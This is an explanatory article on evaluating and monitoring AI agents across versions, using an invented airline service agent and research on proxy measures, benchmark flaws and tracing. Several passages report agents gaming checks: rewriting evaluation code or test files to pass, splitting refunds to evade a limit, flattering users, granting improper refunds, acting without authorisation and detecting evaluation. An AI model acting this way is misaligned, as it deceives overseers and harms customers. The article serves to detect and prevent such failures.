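# Monitoring AI agents across versions: measures, detection of change, and escalation of failures

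## Why an agent has to be measured again after every change

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A language model takes in text and produces more text, one word fragment (a token) at a time. In an agent, some of the text the model produces is a command, for example to look up a booking or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the model produces its next step from all the text so far. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

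Developers change their agents often. Monitoring an agent across versions means checking after each change whether it still behaves as intended, and acting when it does not. Software engineers have long done this for ordinary programs. It is harder with agents because nobody can reliably predict the effect of an edit by reading it, and because the same agent may do different things when given the same request twice.

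### The parts that change

The scaffold is the code around the model. It includes the prompts (standing instructions sent to the model with each request), the tool definitions, the memory of earlier steps and sessions, and the control loop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold a "harness" and treats a test of an agent as a test of the harness and model together.

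A version is one exact combination of model, scaffold, settings and tools. Changing any of them makes a new version, even when the model stays the same. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply engineering methods for industrial equipment to AI and hold that test results support claims only about the exact configuration tested. When a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, the old evidence may no longer be valid, and the affected parts need retesting.

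An agent's written instructions change often, and many of the changes are substantive. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, compared the first and last versions of 2,608 instruction files for coding agents and found that 55% of the revisions changed a rule or a procedure. They also found that adding a rule raised compliance in single answers by an average of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 16 models. Agents working in a test environment also took the required action more often, but four of them kept only about half of that gain when they had to choose whether to open the file. The same rule can therefore have quite different effects depending on how the scaffold delivers it. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and others that held the model fixed through 35 releases of a harness. The tokens used per task rose by over 70%, with no significant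 gain in the share of tasks resolved.

Even without a planned release, outside events can change the conditions an agent works in. For example, a payment provider may alter its service, or customers may start asking about a strike. Engineers call this kind of change drift.

### An airline service agent

An airline might use an AI agent in its customer service chat to handle 10,000 sessions a day. The agent can look up a booking, change it, issue a refund, or hand the conversation to a human employee. It must verify the customer's identity before it opens or changes a booking, and it must pass any refund above $200 to a human.

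The airline is invented, but researchers already test agents on a similar one. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for conversational agents, includes a written policy for an airline agent that books, modifies and cancels flights and handles refunds. Under that policy, the agent must list the details of any change to the booking database and get an explicit "yes" before making it. It may transfer a customer to a human only when the request falls outside what it can do. Pan and colleagues mention a case involving a real airline, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, about a chatbot that gave wrong information on bereavement fares. An agent with a refund tool can make the same kind of mistake and also pay out the money.

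An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of steps it takes in one run. In a simple refund session, the airline's agent might ask for the booking reference and date of birth, look up the booking, work out that the customer is due $140, ask for confirmation, issue the refund and write a closing message.

### Why one version acts differently on the same request

Two customers with identical bookings could type the same words and still get different trajectories. This is partly deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

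Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers process simultaneous requests in batches. The batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round as they add, the order slightly affects the total. The server's load can therefore change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Researchers at the company sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers used calculation routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the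 model ran more slowly.

Each output of an agent becomes part of the input to its next step, so small differences can grow. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories from three models in two scaffolds, running each setup ten times on 500 software repair tasks. The success rate of an unchanged setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

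*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured which parts of an agent's trajectory vary between runs. The study used simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input, so any difference had to come from the model. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times. The sequence of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments, meaning the values passed to each tool, scored only 0.69, and the final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Variation in the tool sequence was correlated with failure, but variation in the arguments was not. The airline should be careful with that last result, because many of the differing arguments in the study were harmless, such as rephrased search queries, whereas a different refund amount could mean paying a customer the wrong sum.

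A stable average can hide all this. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, reports that two runs of the same agent can reach nearly the same success rate but have different outcomes on a meaningful fraction of the tasks. A version's behavior therefore has to be described by how often it does each thing. If the airline's agent skips the identity check once in 1,000 sessions, most people who try it will see it make the check, but about ten sessions a day will go wrong.

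### How a small edit can help and harm at once

Suppose customers complain that chats with the airline's agent take too long. The team adds a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to settle each request in as few messages as possible. Chats get shorter and ratings go up. But the sentence can also affect identity checks and refunds, though it mentions neither. An identity check takes two messages, so the agent now sometimes accepts a name and a flight number as proof. On a $260 return ticket, it might issue two refunds of $130, one for each leg, which closes the case without waiting for a human.

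The team's count of resolved requests would rise in both cases. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 2,211 runs by 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included a change the user had not authorised. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting. On clear requests the share was 4.1%, and at that rate a service of the airline's size would still have hundreds of such sessions a day.

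Real edits have gone wrong in much the same way. *Insights Generator* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agents from their records, describes an automated patcher that revised an agent's scaffold between test rounds. The test score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and the paper traces the fall to a single added instruction, which told the agent to write a best estimate when unsure of a value instead of leaving it blank. Some of the correct answers were blanks, so this sensible-sounding instruction led the agent to fill in cells that should have stayed empty. That error caused 12 of the 13 tasks that got worse to fail.

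Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added a limit on output length to the prompt of Claude Code, its commercial coding agent, on 16 April 2026 because a new model tended to write too much. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the change on 20 April.

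An edit can change many individual outcomes while barely moving the overall score. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tracked individual test questions through automatic prompt revision. On a set of 49 legal questions, one revised prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, which changed 17 outcomes but lowered the score by only one question. These were single answers rather than agent runs, and some of the flips may be ordinary run-to-run variation, which makes the effect of an edit even harder to determine. Mitra and Mahmud also cite work by Ma and others on updates to hosted models, who found that some previously correct answers became wrong in 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved.

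### Offline evaluation and live monitoring

Teams look for such effects in two places. The first is offline evaluation, which means running a version on prepared tasks before or apart from real use. The airline's team might write several hundred customer cases, each with a booking in a copy of the database, and have a second language model play the customer. Because the team built the cases, it knows the right outcome of each. For example, it knows that one passenger is due $180 and that another is using a stolen booking reference. The team can run the same cases on the old and new versions, and stage a fraud without putting a customer at risk. But offline evaluation covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Anthropic warns that automated tests create false confidence when they do not match the way people use the agent.

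Live monitoring means measuring the agent on the real work it does after deployment. It covers requests that nobody imagined, outside systems as they behave that day, and enough sessions for rare failures to appear. For the version that skips the identity check once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that 100 independent offline tests all miss the fault is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. A day of live use would contain around ten instances.

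Those ten are hard to find because the record of a live session includes no correct answer to compare the agent's actions against. By the time anyone reviews the session, the customer has already been affected.

Two other faults in Claude Code show how each method can miss a problem. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. The company thought this was a fair trade because its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it altered the agent's memory so that a session idle for more than an hour would drop its older reasoning once. A bug made this happen on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test, but few prepared tasks include a session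 that resumes after an hour's break.

Live signals did not quickly identify the problem either. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes also affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

Another reason not to rely on offline results alone is that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Such models may behave differently in real use.

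### An immature field

That survey comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and was published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The center reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, which it says had over 250 participants. Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from the workshops and papers. The examples given here for those categories come from the airline.

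| Category | Question | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the agent still verify identity before opening a booking? |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Does the refund system respond in time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do customers understand what the agent changed? |
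| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can a stranger talk the agent into opening someone's booking? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Do refunds follow consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of travellers find refunds harder to get? |

Checking an agent from one version to the next falls mainly under functionality, though the categories overlap. For example, a skipped identity check is also a security problem.

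The survey describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology as still at an early stage. For example, "harness" and "scaffold" mean the same thing, and "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" are often used interchangeably. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." For functionality, Rao and colleagues found more concern about how to monitor it than about what to monitor. Participants and papers pointed to missing baselines and thresholds, a shortage of reliably labelled data, and the difficulty of noticing gradual decline. The survey collects opinions and published excerpts, and its literature search stopped in June 2025, so it is better evidence of what practitioners found hard than of what the newest tools can do.

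The airline's team first defines the behaviour it wants in terms it can count, such as the share of sessions in which the agent runs the identity check before changing any booking. It then records the steps of each session and scores the records using fixed rules, a second model or human reviewers. It summarises the scores as rates that show how dependable the agent is, and compares a new version's rates with the old one's before release. After release, it monitors the same rates in live use. When something looks wrong, the team escalates the case to a person or system with the authority to act, perhaps by switching off the refund tool, and adds the failure to the tests for the next version.

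## Choosing measures that capture the intended behaviour

Suppose the airline's managers want the agent to resolve the customer's problem within policy. No program can count that directly, so the team has to split the goal into requirements it can check and choose something countable to stand in for each one. These stand-ins are called proxy measures, and an agent can do well on them without doing what the managers meant.

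### From a sentence of intent to a scoring rule

"Resolve" describes outcomes. By the end of a session, the customer should have the refund or change they are entitled to and know what the agent did. "Within policy" limits how the agent can achieve those outcomes. The agent must never take certain actions, such as paying out more than $200 without a human, and must take certain steps at the right point, such as checking identity before it opens a booking.

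For each requirement, the team picks an observable, meaning something that appears in the agent's records or the airline's databases. The team then writes a scoring rule that turns the observable into a pass, a fail or a number. A first attempt might look like this.

| Requirement | Observable | Scoring rule | How a badly behaved agent could still score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: the customer gets the change or refund due | Final booking and payment records in offline tests | Pass if the records match the prepared answer | When no refund is due, it does nothing and never explains why |
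| Outcome: the problem stays solved | New contacts about the same booking within seven days | Count a session with no new contact as resolved | It frustrates customers until they give up |
| Forbidden: paying more than $200 without a human | Amount of each refund | Fail if any refund exceeds $200 | It pays $260 as two refunds of $130 |
| Forbidden: changing a booking without consent | Customer's last message before the change | Pass if the message contains "yes" | It asks "Would you like some help?" and then makes a change it never described |
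| Process: checking identity before opening a booking | Order of tool calls | Fail if the agent opens the booking before a check succeeds | It lets a stranger guess dates of birth until one works |
| Process: handing over only what the agent cannot handle | Share of sessions transferred to a human | Lower is better | It holds on to complaints that need a human |

Going back to the reason for a policy usually helps to repair a weak measure. The $200 limit exists so that a person reviews large payouts, so the team should add up all refunds on a booking, across sessions, and compare the total with the limit. For consent, the team could require the agent's message before the "yes" to list the details of the change. That is closer to what the managers want, but a simple rule can't check it, so a person or a second model has to judge. Even the repaired refund measure would miss any excess paid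 in travel vouchers, if the agent can issue them through another tool.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise for simulated customer service. It used four constraints: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, verify identity, and resist attempts to get around the policy. A language model read the full record of each run and looked for violations. Wrong amounts were the most common violation in every model tested. The airline's table covers this kind of error poorly, because only the comparison with a prepared answer would catch a $140 refund that should have been $90. Live sessions have no prepared answer, so the team would need another measure there, perhaps a program that recalculates each refund from the fare rules.

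### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to measure things like personality, which can't be measured directly as height can. They call such a quantity a construct, and "resolves problems within policy" is one too. A test's construct validity is how well it captures the construct.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language model benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. They screened 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it was scored and what its makers concluded. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the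 benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same paper often disagreed. Their agreement on a sample of 46 papers averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out companies' private tests, which are used for most monitoring of agents. These tests can still contain the same mistakes, since an airline that writes 500 test cases has built a small benchmark.

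Bean and colleagues break construct validity into several parts, most of which the airline could check:

- Content validity means that the tasks cover every important aspect of the construct. A set of cases with no group bookings has a gap.
- Ecological validity means that the tests resemble real use. Simulated customers who always have their booking reference ready do not resemble real ones.
- Predictive validity means that test scores forecast later performance. The team can compare each version's offline score with its live results.
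- Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different things do not. If a "resolution" score follows politeness as closely as it follows correct refunds, it may be measuring politeness.

The source of the tasks also matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students sit it without calculators. A model's score on that exam would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Similarly, an airline that builds its test cases from old emails would get customers who explained everything at once. It would learn little about how its agent handles customers who reveal halfway through a chat that they have already missed their flight.

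They also recommend measuring each part of a composite construct separately. An agent that resolves 90% of cases and breaks policy in 5% needs different improvements from one that resolves 70% and never breaks policy, but a single combined score can make them look alike.

### Goodhart's law

A measure that is valid when a team chooses it can become invalid because the team uses it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

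Regressional Goodhart comes from picking the highest score. If a measure M equals the true goal G plus random noise, the top scorer is probably both good and lucky. Suppose the airline tests 20 prompts on 500 cases each, and their true resolution rates cluster around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500). If the best prompt scores 84%, only about 24% of its four-point lead over the average is likely to be real (1 / (1 + 1.8²)), so its expected true rate is about 81%. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect occurs with any inexact measure.

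Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which people observed it. Most chats in the airline's past records ran from four to fifteen messages, and within that range customers with shorter chats may well have been happier. An agent that finishes every chat in two messages is outside that range, and it can only be that quick by skipping the identity check.

In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained against an imperfect score, gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better on average because a writer with more information gives longer and more useful answers. Training a model to write at length then makes its answers longer without improving them. The airline would make this mistake if it noticed that well-resolved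 sessions tend to end with a detailed summary and told the agent to write one every time.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone or something with a different goal to act on the measure itself. If the airline counts cases as resolved based on notes that the agent can write, an agent trained to raise that count may learn to write "resolved" whatever happened. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated this variant as a future concern because the models in the study were too weak for it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites later cases from the research group METR in which agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done.

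The harm from optimising a measure depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, and that long tails, where very large gaps are less rare, favour the strong form. An agent with access to bookings and payments can produce very large gaps. For example, if a thief poses as a customer, the session may still count as resolved and receive a top rating from the thief.

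### Wrong answers in the τ-bench airline tasks

Some measures are faulty before anyone optimises them. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, has been one of the most widely used tests of customer service agents. Its original airline section had 50 tasks. In each task, a language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final state of the database with an answer key.

*SABER*, a 2025 Amazon study by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, found errors in 24 of those 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues, not yet aware of that work, reviewed the same tasks and found 25 faulty ones. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy, so an agent that correctly refused a cancellation failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had database or grading errors. In one of the last eight, the tool for cabin upgrades changed the price but not the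 cabin.

Faults in the tasks made agents look much worse than they were. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often 13 agents completed a task in all five attempts. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they excluded the faulty tasks.

They looked only at failed runs and asked whether the agent was at fault, so their method could not find tasks that passed agents undeservedly. The two teams flagged the same 20 tasks as faulty and cleared the same 21, but disagreed on the other nine. Careful people can therefore disagree about what a correct answer is, even with a written policy.

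Label errors also affect measures that seem unrelated to correctness. An agent that is confident in a right answer, for example, looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 clean tasks, the largest improvement outside accuracy was in how well agents' stated confidence matched their results.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since revised the benchmark's tasks. The project page for *tau2 bench* lists more than 75 fixes in the latest release, τ³-bench, and credits Cuadron and colleagues' analysis. An agent's current score and one from the original tasks therefore come from different tests.

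Expert review does not reliably prevent such errors. BIRD is a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a question into a database query. Its makers had two people label the data independently and an expert check the result, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found pervasive errors in a subset of the data. The airline's team should expect some of its own 500 answers to be wrong. Errors are most likely in tasks that every version fails and tasks that a better model fails more often than a worse one. Kirgis and colleagues used both patterns to decide where to look.

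### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Errors in the agent's favour are easier to overlook, because nobody complains when an agent passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than the 35% scored by a real agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

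An agent that does nothing passes tasks where the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because the right response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. Another 2% of the tasks only required certain text to appear somewhere in the agent's reply, so an agent that copied out the whole database passed those as well, for a total of 40%. The problem was smaller in the retail section, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran the official scorer and found that an empty run passed 5 of 115 tasks.

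Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The empty agent's success violates this condition, because it passes without knowing any ticketing rules. Outcome validity means that a positive score indicates success at the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in the reporting of results in all ten.

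The errors inflated some scores and lowered others, often by a large amount. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. The files were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could replace them without the password. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

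For tests like the airline's, which compare a final state with an expected one, the checklist has three items. The answer key should include every end state that a successful agent could reach, so if a customer would accept either of two flights, both should pass. The comparison should also cover parts of the database that the agent had no reason to change, so that it detects errors such as cancelling a companion's ticket. The expected state should be complex enough that random or trivial changes are unlikely to produce it.

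In an afternoon, the airline can run an agent that does nothing through its test cases and see how many it passes. If 150 of the 500 cases call for refusing a refund, this agent will score 30%, as would one that had crashed. To pass those cases, the team could then require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why no refund is due. The team could also report the refusal cases separately from the others.

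The checklist can improve a test but not perfect it, because it can include only flaws that people have already run into. Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability. One of the test's scoring rules treated a "SLEEP" command in the database log as a sign of a certain attack, though an agent could write the word there without carrying out the attack. Fixing this and a second flaw reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

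### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that did well on the company's measures but behaved badly. ChatGPT is a chatbot rather than an agent, but OpenAI has described its release decision in unusual detail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

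Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, where a small share of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one, those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive test results and released it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

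OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began reverting to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, made the model sycophantic when combined. One of them was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI also used the same kind of rating in its A/B tests. A model trained to please users will tend to pass a test of whether it pleases users, so the A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy.

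OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" and has since committed to blocking launches when proxy measures or testers' judgement point to behaviour problems, even if A/B results look good. It is still unclear how much weight testers' judgement should get. Their complaint was mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI does not say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A team that wants to use such doubts could write them down before each release and later check which were right. It could also test some of them quickly. If somebody suspects flattery, for example, the team could write 50 prompts in which the user is plainly wrong and count how often the model agrees.

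### Scoring outcomes or trajectories

The airline's table mixes scores for the end state the agent produced with scores for the steps it took. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give each.

Scoring outcomes leaves the agent free to choose its own method. If a customer's connecting flight is cancelled, one version might search for flights by date and another by airport, and the difference doesn't matter as long as the passenger gets a good seat. Some developers also argue that an unforeseen shortcut is a sign of ability and that evaluators shouldn't dictate the method. In addition, an agent can't easily earn a good outcome score by imitating the right steps. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, researchers corrupted the content of one database entry in the record of a successful τ-bench run but kept the entry's form. The official scorer, which checks the final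 database, lowered the score from 1 to 0. A scorer that only checked whether the agent had called the right tools in the right order would have passed the corrupted run.

However, the final state does not show every violation. An identity check changes nothing in the booking database, so if the agent skips it and the customer happens to be genuine, the final state is the same as in a correct session and the violation appears only in the trajectory.

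Other violations do leave traces, but a narrow outcome test would not check for them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses 201 tasks designed to expose such violations. In one, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11 a.m., and the attendees include people from partner companies. An agent can move the meeting correctly but also send all of them new invitations without being asked. In another, two emails match the user's description, and the agent forwards one when it should have asked which the user meant. A test that compares the whole state before and after the task would catch the extra invitations. The failure to ask is harder to detect, because the agent may have forwarded the email the user wanted.

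A pass rate also counts all failures equally. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 sound τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on completing tasks consistently, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them on the task score alone could have picked the agent more likely to grant improper requests. With only 13 tasks, the exact ratio might not hold up in a larger test.

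Rules about the process catch these things, but they can also fail acceptable runs. If the team defines the ideal refund session as six steps and fails any run that departs from them, it will fail an agent that looks up the fare rules before the booking, or one that skips a step because the customer has already supplied the information. A better model might do worse on such a test because it has found a better route.

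The solution is to constrain only the steps that the airline has a reason to constrain. The identity rule can require that, before any tool call opens or changes a booking, the same session contains a successful identity check for that booking. The rule doesn't restrict the rest of the conversation, so thousands of different trajectories satisfy it.

Cuadron and colleagues offer some guidance on where such rules are worth writing. They separated steps that change something, such as a cancellation, from steps that only read, and looked at where agents departed from a successful path. On the airline tasks, each additional deviation in a step that changes something cut the odds of success by up to 92%. For an agent that normally succeeds in 80% of cases, the odds are 4 to 1. A 92% cut brings them to 0.32 to 1, a success rate of about 24%. The airline's agent can change things directly only through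 its booking and refund tools, so a few strict rules for those two would cover most of the damage it can do. The main exception is reading a stranger's booking, which changes nothing but breaches that customer's privacy.

### Remedies and their limits

When a measure is imperfect, a team can use several and average the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the idea that different measures of one construct share a signal, while each also has its own errors. Independent errors partly cancel out in the average, but if the errors are correlated, the shared part remains however many measures the team adds. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, averaging removes at most half of the error variance. In April 2025, OpenAI had several favourable measures, but none was designed to detect flattery. The airline gains more from one measure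 with a different source, such as refund totals from the accounts department, than from three more questions in the customer survey.

Averages can also hide failures that must not happen. If a new version raises resolution from 80% to 86% and politeness from 85% to 88%, but lowers identity checks from 100% to 99%, the average of the three rises from 88.3% to 91%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that version would skip the identity check in about 100 of them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint. The airline could likewise reject any version that skips the check in testing, whatever its other scores.

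Hard constraints have weaknesses too. An agent that refuses every request never violates one, so hard constraints only work alongside a measure of outcomes. People will also argue about exceptions, such as whether the agent should refuse to help a grieving relative who lacks the booking reference. If the team adds too many constraints, almost every version will break one, and people will start approving versions despite the violations.

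A team can also withhold some of its measures from the people who write the prompts and from any training process. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items in reserve, because repeated efforts to improve on a known benchmark gradually fit the methods to that benchmark, even if everyone acts in good faith. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning programs, withholds the final test data from the agent doing the work. A separate agent calculates the score, and a third, which the researchers checked against human judgement, reads each trajectory for signs of gaming.

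A hidden test becomes less secret each time it blocks a release, because the developers learn something about its contents. After ten releases they may know it quite well. A failure on a hidden test is also hard to fix, because the person who has to repair the prompt cannot see what went wrong. Although the airline can hide its test cases, it has to show the agent its policy so that the agent can do its job. The agent can therefore still learn to follow the wording of the $200 rule without serving its purpose.

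Reading transcripts can reveal problems that nobody has a measure for yet. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding first what the reading is for. If the aim is to find rare and serious incidents, the search should flag even doubtful cases, because people can check the few hits by hand and missing a real incident could do serious harm. If the aim is to estimate how common a behaviour is, false alarms matter as much as misses. Either way, readers need the full instructions the agent received and written criteria that they have tested on transcripts they did not use to draft them.

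Critics object that someone has to read very long records, and that if a model does the reading, its judgements need checking too. The τ-bench review partly supports this objection. Kirgis and colleagues had two models look for faulty tasks, and the models caught 92% and 96% of those that people had found. But people considered 34% and 27% of the tasks the models flagged to be sound. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished record is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, and that reading a few records closely is worth more than the extra test runs the same money would buy. That seems right when people can confirm a suspected problem by hand.

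Random reading is a poor way to find rare faults. If the agent skips the identity check once in 1,000 sessions, someone who reads 100 random sessions a week will see no example in about nine weeks out of ten. The airline's team would do better to read every session that has more than one refund on the same booking, or several failed identity checks before a successful one. It could then use the remaining time to read a small random sample for problems it has not thought of.

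## Recording what the agent did

The airline's team needs records that a program can search for every session with two refunds on one booking. The usual record is a trace, which captures the whole trajectory of one run as timed steps called spans. A copy of the chat is not enough because it omits the agent's tool calls.

### How a trace is built

The scaffold opens a trace when a session starts and adds a span for every model call, every tool call and every hand-off to a human or another agent. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time, a status that shows whether the step ended in an error, and a list of labelled values called attributes. These can include the arguments and result of a tool call, or the input text, output text and number of tokens of a model call. The team can calculate the cost of a model call from the number of tokens. Each span also holds the identifier of its parent,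 the larger step it belongs to. Software uses these identifiers to arrange the spans as a tree, with the whole session at the top.

The table shows a trace of the airline's agent granting a refund. It leaves out three model calls that only issued the next command, though the total includes their tokens.

| Span | Start | Duration | Input | Output | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session | 0:00 | 107 s | Request for a refund on a cancelled flight | Session closed by the agent | 16,800 |
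| Model call | 0:00 | 2 s | Customer's request | Message asking for booking reference and date of birth | 1,900 |
| Tool: check identity | 0:40 | 1 s | Reference and date of birth | Match | |
| Tool: look up booking | 0:43 | 1 s | Reference | Flight cancelled, $140 due | |
| Model call | 0:44 | 3 s | Booking record | Message offering $140 to the original card and asking for a "yes" | 2,500 |
| Model call | 1:30 | 2 s | Customer's "yes" | Command to refund $140 | 2,600 |
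| Tool: issue refund | 1:32 | 10 s | $140 | Error: timeout | |
| Tool: issue refund | 1:44 | 1 s | $140 | Success | |
| Model call | 1:45 | 2 s | Refund confirmation | Message that $140 is on its way | 2,800 |

The order of the spans shows that the agent checked the customer's identity before it opened the booking. The trace also contains the offer the customer agreed to, which listed the amount and the card. The agent therefore followed the rules on identity and consent in this session.

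The $200 limit is harder to check. The agent sent a refund command for $140, received no answer within ten seconds, and sent the command again. If the payment provider had already processed the first command, the customer received $280 without a human's approval, and the agent's closing message was wrong. The trace shows that this could have happened, but the team needs the provider's records to find out whether it did. Red Hat, a software company, describes a similar case in which an agent created 43 duplicate tickets. The first request had succeeded, but the response timed out, so the agent kept trying. An engineer with the trace could have spotted the loop within minutes.

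### OpenTelemetry's conventions

If each developer invented their own names for these fields, every analysis tool would need a translation for each agent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for telemetry, the data that running software sends out about its own operation. Its semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for the fields. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a typical agent trace has an "invoke_agent" span at the top, with a "chat" span below it for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call.

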